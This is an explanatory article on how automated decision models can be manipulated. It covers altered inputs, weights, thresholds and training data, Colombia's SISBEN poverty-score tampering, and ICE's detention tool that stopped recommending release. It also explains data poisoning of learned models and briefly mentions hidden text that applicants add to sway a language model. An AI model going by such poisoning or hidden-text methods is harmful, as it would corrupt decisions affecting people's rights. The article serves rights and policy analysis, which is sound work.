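# Manipulation of Automated Decision Models and the Risk to Individual Rights

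## How a decision model works and where it can be altered

A decision model is a scoring system, or a program fitted to past data, whose output decides or helps decide how an organisation treats a person. Immigration authorities, welfare agencies, insurers, banks, employers and hospitals use such models to choose whom to detain, whose benefits to investigate, whom to hire and which patients to treat first. The operator is the agency or company that runs the model and can change it. Anyone who can alter the model, its input data or its output has power over the people it is used on, and can use that power without being named as the decision-maker.

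### From a record to a decision

A feature is a fact about a person that a model takes as input. Its weight is how much it raises or lowers the score, and the threshold is the score at which the decision changes. In an invented score for benefit fraud, a mismatch between the income a claimant declared and the income her employer reported adds 3 points, a late form adds 2, and a recent move adds 1. The agency opens an investigation at 4 points. A claimant who sent in her form late and recently moved has 3 points, so the agency does not investigate her.

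This is a rule-based score because people set the points and the threshold, and they could have done so without looking at any past cases. The chapter *Classification* in *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) gives body mass index as an example. The index is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. Treating everyone above 30 as at risk of diabetes makes it a decision model, though probably not a very accurate one.

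In a learned model the weights come from past cases by machine learning. People still choose what the model should predict and which features it may use, but a computer works out the weights that predict best. Suppose the agency wants each point to stand for a doubling of the odds of fraud, and has 1,000 old files to learn from. Of the 100 claimants who had recently moved, 20 turned out to have committed fraud and 80 had not, which is odds of 1 to 4. Of the 900 who had not moved, 100 had and 800 had not, or 1 to 8. Moving doubles the odds, so it earns 1 point. (Real methods fit all the weights together, which makes the sums messier.)

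The French family benefit offices use a real model of this kind to help inspectors choose which households to check for overpaid benefits. Caf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026) sets out its weights. Statisticians fitted the model to about 12,000 files that inspectors had checked at random, 18% of which contained an overpayment of at least €600 lasting at least six months. Having a partner without work multiplies the odds of such an overpayment by 1.3. The multiplier is 2.9 for people who corrected their pre-filled income downwards by an average of more than €150 a month on at least two quarterly declarations, if a specialist unit had not checked the corrections. A multiplier of 2.9 would be worth about a point and a half on the invented scale.

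The French model has no fixed threshold. Inspectors receive a list of households ranked from highest score to lowest and work down it as far as time allows. They may also depart from the list, for instance to reduce travel. This is an override, a human decision that differs from the model's recommendation, and it is not improper in itself. Publishing the weights has not settled whether the model is fair. According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), 25 organisations are asking France's highest administrative court to ban the scoring, in a case that began in October 2024, before the current version existed.

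### Five points of alteration

The claimant in the invented example scores one point too low to be investigated. Someone who wants her investigated can add the missing point, or make it unnecessary, in five places.

| What changes | Effect on the claimant | Who else it affects | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact fed in | A false income discrepancy takes her to 6 points | Nobody | A clerk, an outside attacker, or the person judged |
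| A weight | A move now counts double, so she has 4 points | Everyone else who filed late and moved | An engineer, a vendor, or the head of the agency by instruction |
| The training data | Forged records double the weight on moving at the next retraining, so she has 4 points | The same people, from that retraining on | An outside attacker, a clerk, an engineer or a vendor who supplies data |
| The threshold | It drops to 3, which is her score | Everyone else with 3 points | An engineer, a vendor, or the head of the agency by instruction |
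| The result | She still has 3 points, but her file now reads "investigate" | Nobody | A clerk, an engineer with access to the database, or an outside attacker |

Changing a fact takes the least access. The person judged can do it too, usually in the other direction. If the claimant hides her move, for example, she scores 2. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an applicant who doctors the information in a loan application to get an approval that the lender's model would otherwise refuse. Some models can be manipulated without changing any facts. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (2026) describes an attack in which plain-language comments flip a model's decision.

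Changing the weight affects different people than changing the threshold, although the claimant cannot tell the changes apart because either one gets her the same letter. Doubling the weight on moving adds only people who both filed late and moved. Lowering the threshold to 3 adds them too, along with everyone whose only mark is an income discrepancy. An official who wanted to target people who move often without a jump in the total number of investigations would change the weight.

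Altering the training data can produce the same result, but more slowly. If someone forges 20 files about people who moved and committed fraud, and adds them to the 1,000 old files, the odds of fraud among movers rise from 20 against 80 to 40 against 80, or 1 to 2. These odds are four times the odds among everyone else. Four times is two doublings, so the retrained model gives 2 points for a move instead of 1. The forgeries make up only about 2% of the files, but they double the weight without anyone editing the model itself. Adding or altering training records so that a learned model decides differently is called data poisoning. Bosri and colleagues suggest that a hiring manager could use it to move chosen applicants up the ranking.

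A purely hand-written score cannot be poisoned because it has no training data. Poisoning also does not affect every learned model immediately. Caf freezes its model for several years after building it, mainly to stop the results of past checks from feeding back into the weights, so a forged record would not affect the weights until the next rebuild.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the catalogue of attacks published by the US standards agency NIST, covers much of the same ground for learned models. It describes how an attacker may control the training data, the labels on it, the model's parameters (its weights), the source code or the data about a new case. It counts suppliers of model technology as a way in, because a supplier can put malicious code into a model before the operator sees it. It leaves attacks on the computer platform around the model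 to ordinary cybersecurity. These would include a break-in that overwrites a stored result, although the distinction makes no difference to the claimant.

Usually, changing a fact or result affects one person, while changing a weight, threshold or training set affects the pattern of decisions for everyone. An auditor who compares this year's investigation rates with last year's has a fair chance of noticing a new threshold but almost no chance of noticing one false entry. A claimant may be able to see her own file and find a false entry there, but she cannot see the other files she would need to detect a new threshold.

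The rule has exceptions both ways. A clerk who enters false discrepancies for every claimant from one district changes the pattern one file at a time. Conversely, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Adversarial Multiplicity* that an edit to the weights of a large learned model can reverse one person's decision and leave every other scored person's prediction unchanged, unless the model cannot distinguish someone else's record from that person's. The model has to be flexible enough, which roughly means having at least as many adjustable parameters as there are people scored. The invented score has only three weights, far too few for this, so raising the points for this claimant's move raises them for everyone who moved.

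### Manipulation, error, bias and policy

Plenty of changes to a decision model are legitimate. Manipulation means a deliberate change to the inputs, the model or the outputs that fails at least one of three tests:

- Authority: did the person who made the change have the right to make it?
- Disclosure: did they tell those entitled to know, whether that is the public or a court or auditor overseeing the operator?
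- Stated purpose: does the change serve what the operator says the model is for?

The clerk who invents a discrepancy fails the first test outright. The head of the agency is a harder case. Suppose the head lowers the threshold to 3, announces it, and explains that the agency wants to find more overpayments. People may think the policy harsh or stupid, but it was adopted openly and they can fight it as policy. If the head gives the same order but hides it from the auditors, the change fails the disclosure test. If the head announces a higher weight on moving as a way to find fraud, but really wants to drive a particular group off benefits, the change fails the purpose test, even with full authority and a public notice.

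This definition is wider than the one security researchers mostly use. NIST defines an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a system perform against its intended objectives and in line with the adversary's. NIST's definition fits an intruder well but not an operator, because the operator sets the objectives and can quietly change them.

Models can also produce wrong decisions through unintentional errors. *When is automated decision making legitimate*, another chapter of the textbook by Barocas and colleagues, describes an assessor deciding whether a sick person qualified for a state-funded carer. In the form's field for foot problems, the assessor entered that there were none, because the person was an amputee. Programmers also make mistakes when they turn written rules into code, and these can cause serious harm. Over about twenty years, British courts convicted hundreds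 of postmasters of theft or fraud based on evidence from faulty software.

Unintended bias is harder to separate from manipulation. The same chapter discusses a learned model that a healthcare system used to pick patients for extra care. Its developers had it predict each patient's costs, apparently because they believed that costs reflected need. Black patients cost less than equally sick patients who were not Black, so the model underestimated how much they would benefit. Most accounts treat the choice to predict costs as a mistake, but Barocas and colleagues point out that the goal may have been to save money, in which case the model worked as intended. If that was the goal and the operator told people that the model measured need, the third test would apply. The model's weights would be the same whether the choice was mistaken or deliberate, so telling the two apart requires evidence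 from outside the model about what people knew and intended.

### Measuring a shift between groups

The usual first check for an altered pattern is to compare groups. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups in the share of people who get the favourable decision. *Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) uses the same measure under the name statistical parity difference. The gap runs from 0, where both groups get the favourable decision at the same rate, to 1, where everyone in one group gets it and no one in the other does.

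Suppose the agency scores 100 claimants born in the country and 100 born abroad, and the favourable decision is to be left alone. Under the original weights, the agency leaves alone 90 of the first group and 80 of the second, so the gap is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. Someone then doubles the weight on moving. The decision changes for two claimants born in the country and twelve born abroad, all of whom had filed late and moved. More of those born abroad are affected because they tend to have less settled housing. The agency now leaves alone 88 and 68, and the gap is 20 points, even though the score does not use country of birth. Removing such a feature often achieves little because, as *Classification* explains, several features that are each weakly related to group membership can together reveal it quite accurately.

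In theory, poisoned data can widen the gap between groups to its maximum. Chan and Tong prove this for naive Bayes, a simple learned model that treats each feature as separate evidence. An attacker who can add unlimited records can make the model decide by group alone by giving one group only favourable outcomes, giving the other only unfavourable ones, and scrambling the remaining features.

A gap does not by itself prove wrongdoing, since the example had a gap of 10 points before anyone tampered with it. One false entry against one claimant born abroad would widen the gap by only one point, which no auditor would notice. A gap of zero does not rule out unfair treatment either. *Classification* gives the example of a company that hires from two groups at the same rate but chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other. A fraud office could do the same by investigating ten people from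 each group, choosing on good evidence in the first and at random in the second.

### The rights at stake

Manipulating a decision model most plainly threatens the right to liberty, because a risk score can help keep a person locked up, as it did when a US immigration detention tool stopped recommending release. Models that rank patients for care affect the rights to health and life. An altered score can also undermine the right to social security by setting off a groundless investigation and then a demand to repay money that a household has already spent on rent.

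A change to a decision model undermines equal treatment when it mainly affects one group. In *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026), France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, criticises the over-targeting of some categories of people, who are checked too often as a result. Bosri and colleagues gave 777 people in the United States scenarios about health insurance, hiring, prison sentences and mortgages, and found that participants judged a system's fairness partly by how easily someone could tamper with it.

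Various statutes and treaties also set out two procedural rights, to get reasons for a decision and to have a real chance to contest it. The French ombudsman also found that benefit offices' notices after a check gave insufficient reasons. How much adequate reasons would help a claimant depends on where the alteration was made. If the agency tells her that it found an income discrepancy, she can use her payslips to show that the entry is false. If someone doubled the weight on moving, every fact in her file is true and she has nothing to correct. She would need to learn that a move used to count for 1 point, which is possible only if someone kept the old version of the model. Chou and colleagues recommend that firms keep a dated copy of every version, so that whoever hears a complaint can judge it by the model in use on the day of the decision.

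## Poverty scores in Colombia and the case for secrecy, 1994 to 2019

In 1994 Colombia began to score its poorer households through a system called SISBEN, from the Spanish for "system of beneficiary selection". Municipal officials went door to door with a questionnaire about schooling, work, housing and water supply, and a computer program turned each family's answers into a number from 0 for the poorest to 100 for the least poor. An urban family that scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. After 2002 the score also helped decide who got housing improvements, educational subsidies and food for the elderly.

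SISBEN falls somewhere between a rule-based score and a learned model. According to *Declaración de importancia estratégica del Sistema de Identificación de Potenciales Beneficiarios* (2016), a paper from CONPES, the government's economic and social policy council, the first version used a statistical model to approximate household income. But the result was a fixed table of points, so anyone who had the table could work out a score by hand. A dirt floor earned 0 points and a cement floor 3.6967. A latrine earned 2.4519 and a toilet connected to the sewer 6.8306. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the program, but each municipality chose when to hold the interviews and processed the answers itself.

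### The step at 47 points

In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined about 18 million urban records from 1994 to 2003, covering roughly 40% of the population. Up to 1997, the number of people at each score changed smoothly across the threshold of 47. Some time after July 1997, municipal administrators received the formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998 on, far more people scored just under 47 than just over it. They estimated how far the height of the distribution dropped at 47 each year. From 1994 to 1997 the drop was never more than 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. It was 0.87 in 1998, peaked at 1.68 in 2001 and was still 1.55 in 2003.

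A step like this is suspicious because nothing about poverty would make the number of families drop sharply at a score of 47. Suppose that in an honest census 1,000 families score between 46 and 47, and 990 score between 47 and 48. If the records show 1,300 and 690 instead, someone has probably moved about 300 families across the line, though the records do not show which ones.

Camacho and Conover checked several other possible causes of an uneven distribution. More combinations of answers might produce some scores than others, so they counted the roughly 16 billion possible combinations and found no jump at 47 or anywhere else. Colombia's economy shrank by 4.2% in 1999, but a recession would shift the whole distribution down without creating a sudden change at one score. They also applied the formula to ordinary household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people had no benefits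 to gain by lying, and the distribution was smooth at 47. The municipalities had not switched to interviewing in poorer neighbourhoods either.

When people must apply to a scheme, a step can appear in the scores even if nobody lies, because families who work out that they would score 48 may not bother to apply. That is less of a worry here because officials were told to canvass the poorer neighbourhoods door to door, and the analysis left out the richer ones, where residents had to ask for an interview.

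The step alone does not show who moved the scores. There were stories of families hiding their possessions, and even of people borrowing children for the interview, but the recorded answers suggest that much of the cheating happened in town halls. Camacho and Conover flagged about 415,000 people in families with almost exactly the same answers as another family in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97% fell below the threshold, and 91% had their interviews after 1997. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but all were recorded as having the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and all scored 31.

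The people who manipulated the scores mostly changed the recorded answers and left the program to calculate the result. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from those answers, they usually matched the scores on file. A few people were less careful, and four municipalities had whole-number scores that the formula could not have produced. A test at the threshold detects scores changed by just enough to qualify, so it would have missed the 45,000 people with 31 points, a score far from the threshold.

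### Votes and the price of cheating

Why would a town hall do this? Camacho and Conover model a mayor who can win votes in two ways, by holding more interviews before an election or by lowering the scores of people above the threshold. Slightly simplified, the share of those people whose scores the mayor lowers is

p = k × R × b × (1 − F) / c

Here R is what winning is worth to the mayor, b is what a lower score is worth to a voter, and 1 − F is the share of people above the threshold. c measures how steeply the cost of cheating rises, and k is larger when the race is closer. The pamphlet reduced c, because a clerk who knows the points for each answer knows which ones to change.

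Before scores were lowered, interviews were the easier way to manipulate the system. Many people thought an interview was enough to qualify, and interviews increased around mayoral elections, most noticeably before the 1997 election. The published article's abstract, posted by Hamilton College (2011), calls the timing of interviews "strategic" and the later lowering of scores "corrupt".

The model predicts a larger step where elections are closer, and the data give this some support. A rise of one standard deviation in the competitiveness of the previous mayoral race was associated with a step about 0.18 standard deviations larger in the six months before the next one. The link is modest and comes from only 132 observations. More persuasively, it disappeared when Camacho and Conover looked at the preceding six months, or at the same months a year earlier. Mayors could not serve consecutive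 terms, so any mayor who cheated was presumably helping a party or a later career.

By a rough calculation, about three million people had their scores changed, equal to about a third of the number who should have qualified. The cost was about 7% of the health and social security budget. The cheating only lowered scores, so the families who lost out were poorer ones who might otherwise have received the money. Camacho and Conover accept that the cheating may even have done good if the people it helped were truly in need.

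### When changing a feature pays

Computer scientists study this kind of behaviour under the name strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game with two players. Jury, the designer, publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant, the person judged, sees the rule and may change some features at a cost. Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so a Contestant who would be rejected gains 2 by being accepted, and makes the lowest-cost change that achieves this if it costs less than 2. Jury does well when its decision after the change matches the one Contestant deserved before it.

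The following example uses points from the SISBEN table and invented prices. A family with four basic appliances and a washing machine scores 48.5, which is too high to qualify for the insurance, worth $100 to the family. Leaving the washing machine with a neighbour on the day of the interview costs $5 and lowers the family's appliance points from 4.7194 to 3.0763. Its score falls to 46.86, which is low enough to qualify. Tearing up a cement floor would take off 3.70 points but cost $400, more than the insurance is worth, so the family hides the machine instead. If the table had assigned those 1.64 points to something as expensive to change as the floor, the family's score would have stayed at 48.5.

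If the designer keeps the washing machine in the table, one way to handle hidden machines is to lower the threshold by 1.64 points, to 45.36, on the assumption that every family is hiding one. That would correctly exclude this family, but it would also wrongly exclude a family with a true score of 46 and no washing machine, and only 4% of households in the SISBEN records reported having one. Audits work better because they make hiding the machine a bad bet. If inspectors make surprise visits to one family in ten and fine cheats $1,000, hiding it costs $5 plus an expected $100 in fines, which is more than the insurance is worth. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies this risk of an audit as the element missing from the theory.

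Finding the best rule can be hard even for a designer who knows all the costs. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for cases where the cost of a change splits into one part that depends on where a person starts and another that depends on where they end up. In a test on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their learned model beat a standard one even with only a little gaming. For costs in general, they prove that even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, under a standard assumption, no efficient method can always find even a rule that no small adjustment would improve.

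One practical defence is to prefer features that are hard to fake. Hidden text in a job application, which some applicants use to sway a language model, is easy to add. The second version of SISBEN, Colombia's poverty score, counted the official wealth grade of a family's neighbourhood. According to CONPES, residents asked to have a lower grade entered in the survey, and there were no controls to stop them. The third version dropped the feature.

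However, scoring families on features that are expensive to change does not protect against a dishonest clerk. A family would have to tear up its tiled floor to have a dirt one, but a clerk can change "tiles" to "dirt" in the record as easily as deleting a washing machine. To catch the clerk, the operator has to compare the entries with something the clerk does not control.

### The argument for secrecy

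The Colombian government also tried hiding the formula, writing a new questionnaire for the second version and keeping the new points secret. In 2019 the planning department refused to give Fundación Karisma, a Colombian digital rights group, details of the fourth version's formula. According to *Experimenting with Poverty* (Lopez, 2020), the department argued that disclosure might lead people to alter their records fraudulently, and so endanger "the macroeconomic and financial stability of the country". The formula was still confidential in August 2025, according to Fundación Karisma (2025).

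Agencies and firms elsewhere make much the same argument, usually without mentioning financial stability. Cofone and Strandburg (2019) collect examples in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*. The US tax authority hides both its formula for choosing which returns to audit and the resulting scores. Four insurers defeated a consumer group's request for their scoring models by citing trade secrets and the public interest. Credit bureaus warn that borrowers would hide risky behaviour if scoring methods were disclosed. The argument is probably strongest for tax audits, since people who learn they are outside the audited group can cheat more safely.

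The step at 47 appeared just after the officials who handled the answers received the formula. That is a good reason to keep the points secret from whoever enters the data, or to take data entry away from people who gain by cheating. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if claimants knew the formula. Secrecy did not stop residents from asking for a lower neighbourhood grade under the second version, since anyone could guess that a poor address would help. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" because formulas leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions, though they accept that it may prove necessary for some models.

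Cofone and Strandburg, writing mainly about learned models, argue that disclosure leads to harmful gaming only if four conditions hold together:

- The features are only loosely tied to what the operator really wants to know.
- The disclosure concerns features that people can change.
- Changing them, in whatever combination is necessary, costs less than the better decision is worth.
- The change improves the score without making the person any more deserving.

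The washing machine meets all four conditions. A job applicant's height fails the second, and a borrower's decision to start paying debts on time after learning that lenders care about it fails the fourth. Cofone and Strandburg add that disclosure can be partial. An operator can nearly always reveal what the model predicts, because nobody can game that choice, and can often list the features without their weights. They also expect complicated models to be harder to game, since a person may have to change many features at once. SISBEN's first version lacked this protection because it added up points, so removing 1.64 of them had the same effect whatever else was in the file.

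Their argument is less convincing about false data. They expect false data to matter little, because people can rarely access the records a model uses and operators can check what people report about themselves. In Colombia, families supplied the answers, and local officials could rewrite them afterwards.

### Who loses when the formula is secret

Secrecy also hides what the operator does, which is a drawback even where gaming is a real danger. Cofone and Strandburg warn that operators may exaggerate the threat of gaming to cover up bias or careless design. Operators of weak models have a particularly good excuse because those models really are easy to game, but they could often replace the weak features with better ones.

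In the fourth version of SISBEN, the planning department added a prediction of each household's capacity to earn. Lopez regards this as an attempt to reduce the number of people who could claim. The department said the old score no longer tracked poverty, and CONPES backs this up with a simulation in which the share of people with qualifying scores who were not poor by income rose from about 47% in 2011 to 50% in 2015. Both accounts could be true. Without the formula, a family that loses a benefit cannot tell whether the new version measures poverty better or just excludes more people.

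The department also compared its records with pension and health databases, and marked 653,000 cases as "under verification" because the people in them seemed to have high incomes or to be dead. Such a check could catch a dishonest clerk, but it can also go wrong. El Cronista reports that SISBEN does not notify people individually when their classification changes, so they often find out late. In a case recorded by Rama Judicial (2022), Colombia's judiciary, a man in Bogotá complained that a new survey had changed his score and listed him as the owner of a home he was renting. He could dispute a specific fact, but obtaining a secret formula can take years of litigation, as it did with the US immigration detention tool.

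## The US immigration detention tool that stopped recommending release, 2012 to 2026

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests people it wants to deport. It often has 48 hours to decide whether to hold them until an immigration judge hears their case. In July 2012 ICE began testing a program called the Risk Classification Assessment, which recommends a decision, and by the end of January 2013 offices across the country were using it. It later guided decisions on 350,000 to 450,000 people a year.

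The tool calculates a score from a set of rules. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, reconstructed those rules from documents they obtained by suing the government, and found no sign that ICE had tested whether the points predicted what people did after release. ICE changed the weights, the thresholds and finally the list of possible recommendations, whereas the people who manipulated Colombia's poverty score mostly changed the answers fed into it.

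The US Supreme Court has accepted immigration detention, which is not a sentence for a crime, as a way to stop people from absconding or endangering others. The tool was supposed to measure these two risks. Scholars and advocates for migrants hoped that measuring them would get more people released.

### How the score works

An officer starts by looking for a special vulnerability, such as a serious illness, a disability, pregnancy, sole care of a child or a history of torture. The first version of the tool could not recommend detaining a vulnerable person unless the law required detention or the person had returned after being deported. Supervisors could still detain vulnerable people, and often did. In early 2013, about six months after testing began, ICE was holding 63% of the vulnerable people it was free to release.

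The tool then checks whether detention is mandatory. Congress requires ICE to hold some people, including those it is trying to deport for certain crimes, and the tool recommends detention for them whatever their risk. Evans and Koulish found that the tool treated violating a protection order as a ground for mandatory detention, although Congress had not made it one. ICE may have wrongly told thousands of people that they could not ask a judge for release.

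The public safety score adds up points for a person's criminal record. In the first version, an offence was worth 2, 4, 6 or 7 points depending on its severity. Most old convictions counted for less, so a moderate offence fell from 4 points to 1 after fifteen years. Under a special rule, a charge alone for drink-driving or domestic violence was worth 7 points, as many as intentional homicide. ICE seems to have known that this overstated the danger, since the special rule did not apply when the same program was used to set the level of jail security a detained person needed, and drink-driving was then worth its ordinary 2 points.

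The flight risk score adds points for signs that a person might disappear, such as no stable address, and subtracts points for ties to the community. In the first version, living with close family took off 1 point and having a US citizen spouse or child took off 2.

Each score becomes a low, medium or high level, and the two levels together determine the recommendation. The table covers people whom the law did not require ICE to detain and who had no special vulnerability. Bond is money that a person pays to be released while the case continues.

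| Public safety risk | Flight risk | From July 2012 | From January 2014 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low | Medium | Supervisor decides | Release | Supervisor decides |
| Low | High | Detain, with bond | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| Medium | Low | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| Medium | Medium | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Detain, no bond |
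| Medium | High | Detain, with bond | Detain, with bond | Detain, no bond |
| High | Low | Detain, with bond | Detain, with bond | Detain, no bond |
| High | Medium | Detain, with bond | Detain, no bond | Detain, no bond |
| High | High | Detain, with bond | Detain, no bond | Detain, no bond |

When the tool recommended bond, it added the public safety and flight risk scores and suggested $1,000 for each point of the total. For someone with 12 points for public safety and −3 for flight risk, it would suggest $9,000.

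A supervisor makes the final decision in every case and has to type in a reason to override a recommendation. No reason is required when a case is marked "supervisor decides", whether the supervisor chooses detention or release. This made the number of cases marked that way important later.

The tool was strict from the beginning. In early 2013 it recommended releasing 0.8% of people and detaining 47% without bond. Supervisors released more people than the tool recommended (10%), but they also detained more without bond (76%).

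### Three versions under one president

In February 2013 supervisors were overriding the tool in a quarter of cases. Drink-driving records were one of the main causes of these overrides, because some offices refused bond to anyone who had one, while the tool recommended it. In January 2014 ICE changed the scoring rather than telling those offices to follow the tool. It told its field offices that the change would bring the recommendations closer to their staff's existing decisions.

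The new version lowered the threshold for a medium public safety risk from 5 points to 4 and the threshold for a high one from 12 to 9. Possession of drugs other than marijuana went from 2 points to 4, so a single recent conviction for it now ruled out a recommendation of release. But petty theft fell from 4 points to 2, and close family, a settled address and property each now took 3 points off the flight risk score.

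Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* reports that a government review found the 2014 changes cut overrides from nearly 22% to 7.6%. ICE had adjusted the score to agree with its supervisors, so fewer overrides did not necessarily mean a better tool, and the new score would reproduce any excessive harshness in the supervisors' decisions. Evans and Koulish found no evidence that people once rated low-risk had gone on to commit crimes. The tool also stopped recording some of the disagreement, since a supervisor who detained someone newly rated medium no longer had to justify overriding a release recommendation.

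The February 2015 version followed President Obama's public announcement of new deportation priorities in late 2014. These put people who had entered the country since January 1, 2014 near the top, and ICE built that date into the flight risk score. Entering without permission after it now added 14 points, above the high-risk threshold of 9. Overstaying or otherwise abusing a visa added 7, usually enough for a medium level. The score no longer counted whether someone had absconded before or broken the terms of a bond, which are much more obvious signs of flight risk.

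ICE also removed bond from the list of recommendations. As the table shows, five of the nine combinations of risk now led to detention without bond, up from two in 2014 and none in 2012. The score for suspected gang membership rose to 9 points, which by itself guaranteed a high public safety risk rating. An untested informant's word could be enough evidence of membership.

A hypothetical case shows how these changes could affect one person. Police stop a man for driving without a licence and hand him to ICE. He was convicted of the same offence three years ago. He has been in the country for many years and owns the home where he lives with his family, including a daughter who is a US citizen.

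| | From July 2012 | From January 2014 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two traffic offences | 4 points | 4 points | 0 points |
| Medium public safety risk starts at | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Public safety risk | Low | Medium | Low |
| Family, address, citizen child and property | −5 points | −12 points | −4 points |
| Medium flight risk starts at | −4 | −1 | 2 |
| Flight risk | Low | Low | Low |
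| Recommendation | Release | Supervisor decides | Release |

He fares better under the 2015 version than under the one before, because ICE had stopped counting minor traffic offences. If he had instead crossed the border in February 2014, with the same ties, the new version would have raised his flight risk score from −12 to 10, moving him from low risk to high without any change in his behaviour.

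### Removing release

On June 5, 2017, under President Trump, ICE changed the tool so that it could no longer recommend release. For the driver with two traffic offences, it could now only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. ICE cut referrals by two-thirds at the same time, and the tool began to recommend detention in more than nine in ten cases.

It is hard to tell how much difference this made by comparing 2016 with 2018, because ICE was also arresting different people and its officers were working under a new president. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) uses regression discontinuity in time, which fits one trend to the release rate before the change and another to the rate after it, then measures the gap between them on the day of the change. Attitudes and arrests usually shift over weeks or months, so a sudden drop on June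 5 probably came from the software. The result would be misleading if ICE had also given its officers another new instruction that took effect that day.

Hausman found that the change cut ICE's releases, including releases on bond, from around 10% of decisions to around 5%.

Officers overrode the tool only slightly more often after it suddenly became so severe, and supervisors became more likely to reverse an officer's decision to release. Hausman found that before the change, officers had overridden recommendations of release well over half the time but almost never overrode recommendations of detention. In one study he cites, judges setting bail in criminal cases overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain. He suggests that ICE officers defer more because they answer to their superiors, while judges are independent.

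Release recommendations had been rare for years, and officers rejected most of them, so removing them is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Referrals had let supervisors release people without typing a reason, so the cut in referrals probably caused part of it. Hausman cannot separate the effect of the new recommendations from that of changes ICE made to the flight risk scores at the same time. His data also lack demographic details, so he cannot tell whether the change affected some nationalities or racial groups more than others.

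His estimate suggests that the changes to the tool had a smaller effect than one news report attributed to them. According to the report, quoted in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*, a lawsuit over ICE's records, ICE detained more than 43,000 people with no criminal history in 2017, three times as many as the year before. The report described this increase as an immediate effect of the changes. But if the share of people detained rises from 90% to 95%, the number detained rises by only about 6% for the same number of arrests. The effect on people without criminal records may well have been larger than average, but most of the tripling probably came from ICE arresting more of them.

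### The lawsuit in New York

The best-known figures about the tool come from ICE's New York office. In February 2020 the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) sued on behalf of Jose Velesaca and others whom the office had detained. NYCLU's *Class Petition for Writ of Habeas Corpus* (2020) alleged that since mid-2017 the office had followed an unannounced "No-Release Policy", detaining almost everyone without considering their circumstances. People then waited several weeks to nearly three months for a first hearing before a judge. When judges considered bond, they granted it to about 40% of detainees.

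The evidence included the *Declaration of David Hausman* (Hausman, 2020), a sworn analysis of 20,433 decisions by the New York office. The figures below come from that analysis and cover only people whom the tool rated low on both risks, so they are not comparable with the national estimates of 10% and 5%.

| Period | Low-risk people | Tool recommended release | ICE released or offered bond |
|---|---|---|---|
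| 2013 | 151 | 56 | 85 (56%) |
| 2014 | 331 | 234 | 215 (65%) |
| 2015 | 124 | 79 | 30 (24%) |
| 2016 | 113 | 82 | 47 (42%) |
| January 1 to June 5, 2017 | 155 | 148 | 32 (21%) |
| June 6 to December 31, 2017 | 89 | 0 | 4 (4%) |
| 2018 | 163 | 0 | 5 (3%) |
| January to September 2019 | 70 | 0 | 3 (4%) |

Over the whole period before the change, the office released or offered bond to 47% of low-risk people, and afterwards to 4%. (NYCLU's complaint gives 3%, which leaves out three people who were offered bond.) Hausman told the court that the change in the tool "precipitated" the change in decisions, but it seems to have been only part of the cause. By his own numbers, the office was already detaining four out of five low-risk people in the first five months of 2017, although the tool was still recommending release for nearly all of them.

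After the change, the tool stopped recommending release for low-risk people in New York and usually referred them to a supervisor. In 2018 it referred 144 of the 163 and recommended detention for the other 19. The office detained 158, so supervisors must have chosen detention for at least 139 of the people referred to them.

ICE denied having any such policy, according to the judge's *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Hellerstein, 2020). William Joyce, a deputy director of the New York office, swore that officers considered each person individually. He pointed out that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved people with a conviction or pending criminal charges, and that more people nationwide were missing their hearings after release.

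Joyce's figures do not explain the 96% detention rate in the table, because the tool had already taken criminal records into account when it rated these people low-risk. The figures may explain why the office detained most of the people it arrested. Velesaca himself had two drink-driving convictions, and an immigration judge refused him bond a few days after NYCLU sued.

On March 31, 2020, Hellerstein granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. Later that year, NYCLU and The Bronx Defenders, another legal group, went back to court and accused ICE of refusing to stop using the altered tool, according to ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*. A 2022 settlement ended the lawsuit and required ICE to decide each case individually.

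In March 2025 the same lawyers told the court that ICE had broken the settlement. They said that the New York office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's (2025) summary of a report by the legal news service Law360. That is a detention rate of 99.8%. Joe Biden was president for most of those months.

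It is unclear whether ICE still uses the tool, in New York or anywhere else. The 2025 filing concerns the office's decisions, which could have been the same without the tool. The scores would also matter less under any rule that made detention mandatory for more people, because the tool recommends detention for everyone subject to mandatory detention, whatever their scores.

### Policy or manipulation?

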